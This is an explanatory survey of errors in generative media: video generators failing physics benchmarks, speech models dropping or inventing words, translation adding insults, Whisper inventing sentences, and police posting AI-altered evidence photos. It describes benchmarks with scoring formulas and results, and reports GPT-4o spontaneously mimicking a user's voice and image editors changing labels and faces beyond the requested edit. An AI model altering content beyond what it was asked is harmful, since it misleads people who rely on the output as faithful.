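Simulated balls are very different from the scenes people ask for, so Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real events involving solids, fluids, light, heat or magnets, twice from each of three angles. Their test, Physics-IQ, gives a generator either the first three seconds of a clip or a single frame, usually with a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome, and the generator has to produce the next five seconds. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt said it would, so it matters that the description leaves out the outcome.

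A program marks where the picture changes in the real and generated clips and computes three overlaps, each the shared movement divided by the total movement in either clip. One overlap, $S$, considers only where movement occurs. Another, $T$, also considers when it occurs, and $W$ considers how much there is at each spot. A fourth measure, $E$, is the average squared difference between pixels. The program computes the same four measures between the two real takes, written here with a star, since even a perfect model could not predict chance variation. The original score is

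$$\frac13\left(\frac{S}{S^*}+\frac{T}{T^*}+\frac{W}{W^*}\right)-(E-E^*)$$

with each measure averaged over all clips. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, changed this to a score for each clip,

$$\frac14\left(\frac{S}{S^*}+\frac{T}{T^*}+\frac{W}{W^*}+\frac{E^*}{E}\right)$$

in which no fraction may exceed 1. They then average the clips and multiply by 100.

One of the filmed events is a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. In reality, the chain stops at the duck. Suppose that there are five dominoes on each side and that a generated clip shows all ten falling at a steady pace. Half of the generated movement is then correct, so $S$, $T$ and $W$ are all 0.5. If the two real takes overlap by 0.8 on each measure, the three fractions are $0.5/0.8=0.625$. With a pixel error of 0.005, compared with 0.002 between the real takes, the fourth is 0.4. The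 clip's score is

$$\frac14(3\times0.625+0.4)\approx0.57$$

or 57 out of 100, even though the clip is wrong about the only physical question in the scene, whether the duck stops the chain. A Physics-IQ score is therefore not the percentage of events that a model predicts correctly. It can also be too harsh, because a camera zoom changes pixels everywhere without breaking any law.

### Whether realistic clips had better physics

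The first results, from January 2025, are now out of date. The best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0. Motamed and colleagues also showed pairs of real and generated clips to a multimodal language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked which was generated. It identified Sora's clips only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By this measure, Sora made the most realistic clips despite having the lowest physics score.

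Realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated across the eight models. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so a weaker one could have gone undetected. Sora also lost points for cutting between shots, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics. Still, the experiment shows that a video can look realistic and get the physics wrong.

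### Scores for the models of 2026

Rädsch and colleagues found that 69 of the 198 test clips had unclear descriptions and 59 contained irrelevant movement, such as a grabbing tool moving. After correcting both problems, they tested six generators in spring 2026. xAI's Grok Imagine Video scored highest at 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo-1.5 (33.4), Wan 2.2 (32.2), Cosmos3-Nano (29.1), Sora 2 (26.5) and P-Video (25.3).

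With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026. The researchers confirmed the drop with further runs. A user who judged the service when it was released could have been relying on a noticeably different one six months later.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid comparing a clip with one correct recording. They test whether two objects in the same clip obey the same law. In one scene, blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps. Gravity and friction are both proportional to the mass $m$, so it cancels:

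$$ma=mg\sin\theta-\mu mg\cos\theta\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=g(\sin\theta-\mu\cos\theta)$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration, $g$ the strength of gravity, $\theta$ the slope and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. The blocks should reach the bottom together, whatever the camera angle or frame rate. If they take times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the clip scores

$$1-\frac{|t_1-t_2|}{t_1+t_2}$$

If the two blocks on the ramp took two and three seconds, the score would be 0.8. None of the six generators tested, which included Google's Veo 3.1, averaged more than 0.42 over eight kinds of motion, though all scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality. On the ramp, a score of 0.42 would mean that one block took almost four times as long as the other. The average is harder to interpret because some kinds of motion are scored simply as right or wrong. It may also overstate how well the generators did,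 since the researchers first removed clips that failed to show even the basic motion, such as an object falling when dropped.

The most recent results come from *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026). *PVBench* uses vision programs to estimate quantities such as size, position and speed from generated clips, and checks whether they obey physical laws. An AI judge scores features that are hard to measure, such as changes of material. These are the scores out of 100 for clips generated from text alone.

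| Generator | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Motion and persistence | Mechanics and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

Seedance 2.5, the best generator overall, also leads on mechanics, so the abilities are related. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 37 points for following the prompt and only 11 for mechanics. Wan 2.2 nearly matches Seedance 2.5 on visual quality but is almost ten points behind on mechanics. Comparisons between columns need care because the researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand and errors by the vision programs can lower a generator's score.

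### Better laws or more examples

Motamed and colleagues expected larger and more varied training sets to improve the physics of generated video, just as language models learn grammar by predicting text. Scores on their original test have since risen. Among generators that start from a single image, the best score was 22.8 in early 2025, and Wan 2.2 later reached 35.4. By June 2026, the highest recorded score was 62.6, from a method that uses a separate predictive model to steer the generator. These scores show progress, but they don't show that size alone was responsible.

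Targeted data can help as well. Zhang and colleagues made 1.5 million animated clips from their 150 kinds of scene and used them to train a 16-billion-parameter generator. In a blind comparison by 20 raters, it ranked first among the four models that continue a video directly, and third of 14 overall. But the comparison used new examples of the same 150 kinds of scene, which corresponds to testing inside the training range in the ball experiments. The ranking also doesn't measure how often the top model's clips were correct.

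The other reading is that generators match remembered examples instead of learning physical laws. The squares that turned into balls are the clearest evidence, because the researchers knew everything in the training data. Larger models show similar signs. Motamed and colleagues gave Google's Lumiere a clip of a red pool table, and it immediately turned the table green, the usual colour. In *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Nvidia's Cosmos often left objects hanging in the air when the researchers removed the ground. It also merged several objects into one mass before they touched.

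Thozhiyoor and colleagues found no benefit from size when they compared the 5- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Wan 2.2 and the 2- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos 2.5. This counts against the hope that larger models will be enough to fix the problem, but the comparison wasn't designed to test whether better data would help.

*Programmatic Video Prediction* describes a system that represents motion explicitly, using a language model to predict video through programs. With only 10 or 100 training clips, it beat all of Kang and colleagues' networks at predicting motion at constant speeds outside the training range. However, the language model's training text probably described constant motion many times, so this isn't evidence that a system can learn the law from 10 clips alone.

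The two readings are partly compatible. A generator that only matches examples will still improve as its examples cover more of the world, and most requests will then resemble those examples. It will still fail on rare events, and users can't tell where its coverage ends. The evidence for matching is strong for the small networks in the ball experiments but suggestive at best for commercial generators, because outsiders can't check whether a test scene resembles something in the training data.

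### Where a wrong clip could do harm

These studies document errors in clips, but none measures how often people trusted a wrong clip or how they were harmed as a result. The harms below are therefore inferred from the errors.

Robotics is the most direct route from these errors to harm. Developers increasingly treat video generators as world models, systems that predict how a scene will change, so that a robot can plan or practise without touching anything. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that physical errors undermine this use, and that a robot can't learn to handle objects from a clip if their sizes are wrong. A robot trained on video from a network that speeds up a slow ball, as Kang and colleagues' did, would learn to reach for the ball too early. The mistake might go unnoticed until the robot tried to catch a real one.

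Thozhiyoor and colleagues give a worrying example for teaching, the ramp experiment. Their generated clip of one sliding block looks plausible, but in another clip two blocks of different mass wrongly arrive at different times. If the heavier block arrived first, the clip would seem to confirm the common mistake that heavy things always fall faster. A physics pupil would have no reason to doubt it, and would not learn what was wrong from a label saying that AI made the clip.

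News organisations could have the same problem if they used a generator to illustrate a crash or a collapse. The generator would have to invent the speeds and the order of impacts, and viewers could mistake these for findings. A wrong speed, unlike a sixth finger, can't be seen in a single frame.

Automatic checking is not yet reliable. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested whether four vision-language models could detect violations of physical laws in simulated clips. The best was right 67% of the time, and most performed close to chance.

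For robots at least, developers can avoid relying on the generator to predict motion. *VeriPhy* (2026) describes a system in which a physics simulator computes the movement and the generator supplies only the appearance. For a ball thrown across a field, the generated path typically stayed within about a pixel of the simulated one, though accuracy varied by type of scene.

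## Generated speech that adds, drops or repeats words

People who hear generated speech rarely have the script, so they can easily miss a dropped or invented word. More training data hasn't removed such errors. NExT-GPT's developers had only 46,000 captioned sound clips. OpenAI trained its transcription model Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech, but its transcripts still include sentences nobody spoke.

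### From text to sound tokens

Many current speech generators are language models that predict short pieces of sound, called acoustic tokens, in place of words. The user supplies a text and often a short recording of the voice to copy, with its transcript. The model predicts the tokens one at a time, and a decoder turns them into sound. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech*, write the probability of a clip as

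$$P(\text{clip})=\prod_{i}P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1};\;v,r,w)$$

Here $s_i$ is the next token, $s_1$ to $s_{i-1}$ are the tokens so far, $v$ is the voice recording, $r$ its transcript and $w$ the text to read aloud.

The text determines which words should come next, while the sound so far determines what would follow smoothly. A model can produce fluent speech from the second kind of information alone, which is why invented speech often sounds natural. To measure the text's contribution, Liu and colleagues ran the same model with the text (giving probabilities $p_E$) and without it ($p_A$). The gain for a token is

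$$G_i=\log p_E(x_i)-\log p_A(x_i)$$

Suppose only two tokens are plausible. One fits the text and has a probability of 0.30 with the text and 0.05 without it, so its gain is $\log 6\approx1.8$. The other only continues the previous sound and has a probability of 0.25 with the text and 0.40 without it, so its gain is about $-0.5$. Ordinary sampling picks the wrong token almost as often as the right one. Once picked, the wrong token becomes part of the sound so far, and every later prediction builds on it.

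In real clips, the gain was lower where an error began than at comparable points without one. Over the whole stretch of wrong speech it was slightly higher than normal, so the text had regained its influence without bringing the speech back to the right words. The researchers' remedy therefore acts on every choice of token, using the score

$$\log p_E(x_i)+\alpha(1-C_i)\max(0,G_i)$$

where $C_i$ is the total probability that the plausible tokens have without the text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the example $C_i$ is 0.45, and with $\alpha=1$ the odds in favour of the right token rise from 1.2 to 3.2. Across four models, the method cut word or character errors by up to 55.6%.

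A system that flags speech only when the model's confidence is low would miss some of these errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes cases in which the model's uncertainty fell while it was skipping or repeating characters.

### Losing the place in a long script

*Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Wang, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) found attention heads that track the current position in the text as a model reads it aloud. Attention heads are the parts of a model that weigh which earlier tokens to use. The paper found these position-tracking heads in two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS and in another open model, VoxCPM2. The speech left out words when the tracked position jumped ahead, and the model went on producing speech that wasn't in the text when the position stopped moving.

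The researchers tested the models on 144 scripts from customer support calls, with ten runs per script. A speech recogniser transcribed each result, and they computed the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the script. At least ten missing words in a row counted as a skip, and at least 20 substituted or inserted words in a row counted as a hallucination. The smaller Qwen model produced a skip or a hallucination in 146 of 1,440 runs.

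| Generator | Scripts under 500 words, mean and worst WER | Longest scripts, mean and worst WER | Longest scripts after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.7% and 5.4% | 16.6% and 35.2% | 2.9% and 3.4% |
| Qwen3-TTS, 1.7 billion parameters | 2.6% and 5.0% | 29.9% and 47.8% | 2.8% and 4.2% |
| VoxCPM2 | 2.8% and 5.4% | 18.1% and 35.0% | 15.9% and 32.3% |

"Worst" means the worst of the ten runs. The longest scripts had at least 1,500 words for Qwen3-TTS and at least 1,300 for VoxCPM2. The larger Qwen model did worse on the longest scripts than the smaller one.

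The repair is a program that divides the script into equal parts and uses the attention heads to count how many steps the model spends on each. If the model passes a part too quickly or stays on it too long, the program goes back to where the trouble began, changes the random seed and temporarily forces the attention to follow the text. For Qwen3-TTS this removed nearly all the extra errors on long scripts, which is good evidence that lost alignment caused them. VoxCPM2 still skipped or invented words in 57% of runs on its longest scripts, down from 70%, so it probably has another problem as well.

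Word error rate counts every word equally, so speech with a low rate can still contain a serious mistake. If a generator drops only the word "not" from a 1,000-word medicine leaflet, the rate is 0.1%.

### Counting invented speech

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) used a quicker method that needs no transcript. They flagged a clip if it lasted more than one second per word of text, or more than one and a half times as long as a real recording of the same words. Their test set had an hour each of audiobook readings, meetings, acted emotional dialogue and air-traffic-control radio. The rule flagged 4.1% of Qwen3-TTS clips when the model received a voice recording with its transcript, and 2.5% when it received only a numerical summary of the voice. It flagged 18.5% of clips from an older model, XTTS-v2.

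Two of the researchers then listened to 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips and found invented, repeated or missing words in 54 and 3 of them. They conclude that the rule overestimates the true rate. But unflagged clips are far more common than flagged ones, so a 3% error rate among them matters. If the sample is typical and the rule flags a share $f$ of clips, the true rate is about

$$0.54f+0.03(1-f)$$

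For $f=4.1\%$ this gives 5.1%, which is higher than the flagged share, and for XTTS-v2 it gives 12.4%, which is lower than the flagged share. The rule overestimates only when it flags more than about 6% of clips. These corrections are imprecise because they rely on only three errors among 100 unflagged clips.

A user's mistake can also cause invented speech. When Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word in the transcript that accompanied the voice recording, the share of flagged Qwen3-TTS clips rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. For three-word transcripts, it reached 65%. A recogniser detected the replacement word in 7.0% of the new clips, usually as the first word. Someone who gets a word wrong in the transcript could therefore hear that word at the start of an unrelated message.

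### Repeated words

Speech generators make more mistakes when a sentence repeats the same word many times. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on sentences such as "The dog was very big", with "very" repeated up to 32 times. Each sentence had a control of the same length, with different words in place of the repeated ones. When the sentence had six or more repetitions, the models produced the right number 18.2% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the controls. In a further test with 128 repetitions, the median clip contained only 17.

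Few real texts repeat a word six times in a row, but the models also made errors when the repeated words weren't adjacent. When two words alternated, four of the models got the count right 47.9% of the time. VITS, an older design that predicts a duration for each piece of text, showed no such gap, though it was less accurate on the controls.

The experiment also showed that automatic checks can be unreliable. On 108 recordings with a known number of repetitions, Whisper returned no words for 60 and found a median of a quarter of the repetitions in the rest. Borodin and colleagues switched to a recogniser without a language model, which found a median of 100%. An error rate measured with Whisper may therefore partly reflect Whisper's own mistakes.

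### Insults added in translation

Speech translation is the clearest case of harm, because an invented word can make the speaker appear to insult someone. Meta's SeamlessM4T translates speech from about 100 languages into speech in about 35. In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the system translated "a stocky girl", in the sentence "Just so you know, I'm a stocky girl", into Spanish as "a stupid girl". They suspect that many such errors arise because the model can't translate rare words.

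Translated speech sometimes contains abusive language that is absent from the source, which Meta calls added toxicity. Meta measures it by transcribing the translation with Whisper and searching the transcript for words on a list of toxic terms in that language. A translation counts if it contains more of these terms than the source does. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) reports that on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud, the average rate in spoken translations was 0.12% into English and 0.16% from English. On HolisticBias, which has 472,000 English sentences describing people, the average was 0.13%.

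When people checked the items flagged in written translations from English on FLEURS, only 16.3% were really toxic, which would reduce the reported rate of added toxicity from 0.21% to about 0.03%, or one sentence in 3,000. On HolisticBias, 97% to 98% of the flagged items were toxic. Of the written translations of sentences about sexual orientation, 0.62% contained added toxicity, compared with 0.37% for age, the least affected category.

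Rates by language are harder to interpret, because the method can only find words on its lists. Native speakers on Costa-jussà's team confirmed 826 toxic translations of HolisticBias into Spanish and 231 into Catalan, or about 0.18% and 0.05% of the sentences. Spanish had the higher rate even though it has far more speech and text to train on. When *Seamless* (2023) tested the method on recordings that people had labelled toxic, it detected 46% of them in Russian, 33% in Spanish, 17% in Swahili, 2% in Bengali and none in Mandarin. A low rate in Bengali may therefore mean only that the method missed the toxic words. The researchers also excluded Igbo, Burmese, Nepali and Assamese, because problems with the lists and with splitting text into words caused too many detections.

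These rates don't show whether languages with less training data fared worse, but general translation quality gives a little indirect evidence. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (2025) reports that the second version of SeamlessM4T scored 28.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, for languages with plentiful data and 28.2 for those with little. Those scores are for written translations into English, and a system with a good average score can still produce insults on rare occasions.

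Meta's remedy, MinTox, checks each translation for toxic words. If it finds one and the source has none, the system bans that word and translates the sentence again. The measured effect on the second version of SeamlessM4T depends greatly on who or what measures the toxicity. MuTox, the other measure below, is a trained classifier that doesn't rely on word lists.

| Translations of HolisticBias | Added toxicity by word list, before and after | Added toxicity by MuTox, before and after |
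|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.15% to 0.03% | 0.39% to 0.37% |
| Speech | 0.15% to 0.03% | 0.26% to 0.25% |

The word-list result looks much better partly because MinTox bans the words that the measure counts. But toxicity measured with MuTox also fell clearly in written translations of FLEURS from English, from 0.08% to 0.01%, so the improvement isn't only a result of banning the counted words. A translation may still be wrong after the insult is removed. The system had translated "a hearing-impaired girl" into Catalan with an obscenity, and after the ban it produced a meaningless phrase containing the word "herring".

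Spoken translations can also lose words. Human raters gave some of SeamlessM4T's written translations top marks but scored the spoken versions much lower. When the researchers inspected 25 of these spoken versions, about half were missing their endings. In a separate exercise, Meta employees tried to provoke serious errors in the model's second version and found them in 59 of 301 spoken outputs. Of these, 22 involved toxicity, seven numbers and six instructions. Across speech and text, only about a quarter of the toxicity errors were additions, while 48% removed abuse that was in the source, which could be more harmful than adding an insult if the listener misses a threat.

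Speakers in a live conversation can't review the translation before the other person hears it. *Joint speech and text machine translation* therefore recommends treating translation systems as aids, not as replacements for reliable interpreters, especially in legal and medical decisions.

### Replies in the user's own voice

A speech generator can also use the wrong voice, even when its words are correct. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, could spontaneously mimic the voice of the person speaking to it. This is likely because the conversation already includes the user's voice, which makes more speech in that voice a plausible continuation.

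OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) acknowledges unintentional voice generation as a remaining weakness. OpenAI allowed the model to use only preset voices made with actors. A separate classifier checks the audio as it is produced and blocks it if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset. In internal tests, the classifier caught 100% of what OpenAI considered meaningful deviations, including clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. OpenAI therefore called the remaining risk minimal.

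That result applies to the 2024 version of GPT-4o and can't be assumed for OpenAI's later voice models. Newer open models still have unstable voices. Wang and colleagues compared the speaker in Qwen3-TTS clips with the target voice in eight-second windows. With two minutes of reference audio, the lowest similarity was 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match. In the lowest-scoring clips, they heard the voice change to another speaker or become severely distorted. Averaging over the whole clip had hidden these moments. Their alignment repair raised the minimum to 0.47, so when a model loses its place in the text, this seems to affect the voice as well as the words.

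### Sentences that Whisper invented

The best evidence on consequences comes from transcription, where the input is speech and the output is text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 audio clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). The researchers judged 38% of these, or about one transcript in 260, harmful because they perpetuated violence, made up associations or implied false authority.

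Recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity had higher rates of invented text, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Long pauses are common in aphasia, so the people most exposed already have difficulty making themselves understood. They may also find it hardest to correct a transcript that attributes a violent remark to them. The study examined the content of the invented text, but not what happened to the speakers afterwards.

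*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most invented text in speech transcripts. This is plausible when an invented sentence abruptly changes the subject, but less so when an invented detail fits the conversation, particularly if the reviewer doesn't have the recording.

Later versions of Whisper still add words that nobody said. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, produced text for 40.3% of them, often a polite acknowledgement or a phrase typical of subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used another set of such recordings and measured rates of 86.88% for large-v3 and 72.63% for the much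 smaller Whisper small. These rates can't be compared with the 1% in *Careless Whisper*, because most of the AphasiaBank clips contain speech.

Researchers have had more success by modifying the model. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal representations during transcription, which reduced the rate for large-v3 to 27.33% with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports cutting the rate on non-speech audio by more than 80% without making speech recognition worse. Distil-Whisper, a smaller model, was less prone than the original to inventing text in long recordings, even though training it on Whisper's transcripts could have passed on the fault.

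## Altered photographs: police evidence and a false face

Anyone who doubts an AI transcript can check it against the recording, if the recording still exists. In the summer of 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, still had the original of a photograph that ChatGPT had altered, but they publicly defended the altered version before comparing the two. Six months later in Minneapolis, an AI-generated face spread online as that of a masked federal agent, and there was no original to compare it with.

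### Three days in Westbrook

In late June 2025, Westbrook police arrested six people at a house on Brackett Street and seized drugs including methamphetamine and fentanyl. On the evening of 29 June, the department posted a photograph of the haul on Facebook. It showed bags of white powder, a scale, a spoon and other paraphernalia on a countertop. Womack reported in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media* that an officer had wanted the department's badge in the picture and had asked ChatGPT to add it.

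Hundreds of commenters criticised the picture, pointing to malformed lettering and muddled lines. On Tuesday morning the department posted a denial. It said that illicit drugs often come in packages with gibberish on them and that this packaging was "most likely foreign". It also suggested that the packages' makers had used AI to design them.

The officer then showed the original photograph to Captain Steven Goldberg, and they noticed the differences. The real labels were in English, and ChatGPT had obscured some of the items and removed others. By about one o'clock that afternoon, the department had deleted both posts and published the unaltered photograph with a correction. The Sun Journal ran a staff photographer's picture of the drugs, taken the same day.

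The denial is harder to excuse than the first mistake. The commenters had found a real fault, and the department explained it away with something that is true of many drug packages. Garbled lettering is normally a sign that an image generator was used, but the officers' experience gave them an innocent explanation, plausible enough that they posted it without opening the original file.

Goldberg told Womack that the officer had used ChatGPT without asking the leadership, and that nobody in the department knew it could change a photograph in this way. The department has since stopped using AI for its social media posts.

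### Why adding a badge changed the labels

An ordinary photo editor lays a badge over the picture and leaves every other pixel alone. Many AI editors generate a whole new picture instead. If $y$ is the photograph and $c$ the instruction, the editor draws its result from a probability distribution over complete pictures:

$$\hat{x}\sim p_\theta(x\mid y,c)$$

The photograph influences what the editor generates, but the editor doesn't copy any pixels from it. A bag of powder in the result is newly generated to resemble the original. Small print is especially likely to come out wrong, since an autoencoder loses much of it when compressing the picture.

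*GPT-ImgEval* (2025) examined the image generator in GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT's pictures at the time. ChatGPT lets users brush over the area they want changed, but the system regenerated the entire picture. Even when the prompt asked for no changes, the results often differed noticeably from the originals in lighting, colour and the identity of the people shown. Some were cropped or had different proportions.

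OpenAI has not published how GPT-4o's image generator works, so the paper tried to infer it. It trained a classifier on 10,000 pictures from a diffusion-based generator and 10,000 from a rival design, and the classifier consistently labeled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion-based. The paper suggests that diffusion may explain why a local edit shifts the whole picture. The evidence that GPT-4o uses diffusion is only suggestive, because the classifier had just two categories and would put each picture in one of them even if GPT-4o used neither design.

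Software can prevent unwanted changes by restricting the edit to a region, a technique called inpainting. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and let $g$ be the generated picture. The result is then

$$\hat{x}=m\odot g+(1-m)\odot y$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the pictures pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the second term is simply the original photograph, so a label there can't change. The guarantee holds only if the program combines finished pixels. If it combines latents, the decoder still redraws everything. *GPT-ImgEval* names ComfyUI, a program for running image generators, as one that supports proper local editing.

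Developers have reasons not to always work this way. A user who removes a lamp from a photograph will usually want its light to disappear from the table too, and a tight mask around the lamp would leave the light behind. In one of the paper's tests, models had to change a cat's reflection in a mirror into a tiger. Only GPT-4o succeeded, leaving the real scene unchanged and giving the tiger the cat's pose.

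Finding the right region automatically is also difficult. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes a method that estimates the region from the instruction and preserves the image's latent representation elsewhere. The method reduced unintended changes without making the editor worse at following instructions. But when the generated part departed from the original layout, the result could look like two pictures stitched together. One editor in the comparison, which had no such restriction, changed a woman's appearance although the instruction had nothing to do with it.

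None of this was necessary in Westbrook, because the badge did not need to cast a shadow on the bag of powder. Any program that can place one picture on top of another would have been enough.

### Measuring changes nobody requested

*GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI image editors change parts of a picture they were not asked to change. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used GPT-4o to help write 1,080 instructions, such as to change an object's colour or replace some text, for 856 photographs and illustrations. For each instruction, programs outlined the object to be edited and people checked the outline.

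They had GPT-4o answer a multiple-choice question about each edited picture to check whether the editor had followed its instructions. GPT-4o got only 17% of these questions right from the unedited pictures, so a correct answer is good evidence that the edit took place. In a separate test, they used a program to line up the original and edited pictures and compare everything outside the outline. An editor that ignored every instruction would get a perfect score on this second test, so the two scores need to be read together.

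| Editor | Instructions carried out | Structural similarity outside the edit | Mean squared error outside the edit | Similarity of meaning outside the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.0% | 0.57 | 3,952 | 0.949 |
| OmniGen | 60.7% | 0.46 | 4,752 | 0.894 |
| MagicBrush | 48.3% | 0.87 | 1,529 | 0.949 |
| OneDiffusion | 29.8% | 0.96 | 522 | 0.981 |

Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark, and a value of 1 means two pictures are identical. GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI had released that spring, was by far the best at carrying out instructions, but it scored only 0.57 on structural similarity. Its root mean squared error was about 63, so pixel values that should have stayed the same typically changed by about 63 on a scale of 255, compared with 23 for OneDiffusion.

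The last column comes from CLIP, a network that compares what pictures show. By this measure, GPT-Image-1 did as well as MagicBrush. Qian and colleagues conclude that it preserves meaning better than exact appearance, and suggest that users pick the measure that suits their purpose. Judging by meaning is sensible for an advertisement, but a photograph of evidence needs to show the actual bag and label that the police seized.

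The pixel measures are too harsh in some ways. A slight change of framing or a warmer tone alters nearly every pixel without making anything false, and the program could only partly correct the framing. Some instructions also involved moving an object, which requires changing pixels outside its old outline.

In other ways they are too lenient. If an editor completely rewrites a label that covers 0.5% of a photograph, changing each of the label's pixels by 63 levels, that adds only $0.005\times63^2\approx20$ to the mean squared error, compared with a total of 522 for the most faithful editor in the table. A picture could therefore score very well and still show the wrong name on a package.

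Later editors change less. *PICABench* (2025), which tests edits with physical consequences such as changes of light, measured the area outside the edit with the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and a higher ratio means less change. GPT-Image-1 scored 15.2 decibels and its successor, GPT-Image-1.5, scored 20.4, which means the typical difference fell from about 44 levels of brightness to about 24. Google's Nano Banana scored 22.9 and the newer Nano Banana Pro scored 22.6. The newer Google model made better edits but was no better at preserving the rest of the image.

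As of August 2026, *MIEScore* (2026) ranked GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image as the most consistent at preserving important attributes of the source pictures. Such rankings help users choose an editor, but they don't show that any editor is safe to use on evidence. *GEditBench v2* (2026) has the same limit. Its AI judge compares two edited versions of a picture and picks the one with fewer or milder changes beyond those instructed. The chosen version may still have an altered label if the other version has more or worse changes.

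### Banknotes, a bass guitar and a suspect

A year after Westbrook, the Vancouver Police Department made nearly the same mistake with a photograph of seized drugs and cash. Steacy (2026), in *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash*, reported for CTV that the picture appeared to show $50 bills labelled "20". A police spokesperson said the department had used software to remove the names of the accused. The department took the picture down and posted the original, cropped to exclude the names.

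The police could have cropped the photograph instead. Removing a name only requires deleting some pixels, but a generator has to put something in their place, and if it redraws the whole picture, it also redraws the money. The picture was labelled "made with AI" on X but had no label on Facebook. One commenter asked whether the police were faking evidence now. The department did not answer Steacy's questions about whether it had a policy on AI or whether using AI might undermine public trust.

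In September 2026, Auckland police posted a photograph of an officer and three music shop workers with a stolen bass guitar, which the police had found after more than three years. The caption described a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters told the police it was worth $600. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written summary of reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, which broke the story, relays the shop manager's account that the bass was a Fender. He said police told him they had used AI to improve the picture because the bass looked "too blurry" in the original.

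In their statement, the police called the photograph "genuine" and said that a staff member had used AI to "enhance the focus". An AI enhancer fills a blurred area with detail that would be likely on such an object, and a Squier logo is likely on a bass of that shape. Both police descriptions are reasonable for someone who thinks that sharpening brings out what is already there. *GPT-ImgEval* found that GPT-4o often added detail without being asked, returning clear, detailed pictures even when the prompt explicitly requested blurry ones. The police have not said which tool the staff member used.

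New Zealand's police already had a policy requiring staff to label generative AI output as AI-generated and name the tool, unless there was a clear operational reason not to. The staff member did neither. With a label, readers would have had reason to be suspicious, but they would not have known to doubt the logo in particular.

Pennington (2026), in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*, reported from official documents that the force had already broken its own safeguards several times in 2024 and 2025 while using generative AI in investigations. According to News Wire, the force had also stopped a trial of the transcription tool Whisper in March 2025 because of misuse, then restarted it that September. The police acknowledged that switching Whisper off had made staff more likely to turn to unapproved tools. This is an argument against relying on a ban alone, since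 officers can sharpen a picture on any phone.

The sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, published an AI-altered image to help identify people connected with a break-in at the East Carolina Motor Speedway. Weston (2026), in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, reported that the office took the image down and that Sheriff Drew Robinson banned the use of AI to enhance photographs of suspects.

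Using an altered photograph to appeal for witnesses is riskier than using one to show recovered property. The owner of a stolen bass can say when the picture is wrong, but when the police don't know who a suspect is, they have nobody to ask whether the picture is accurate.

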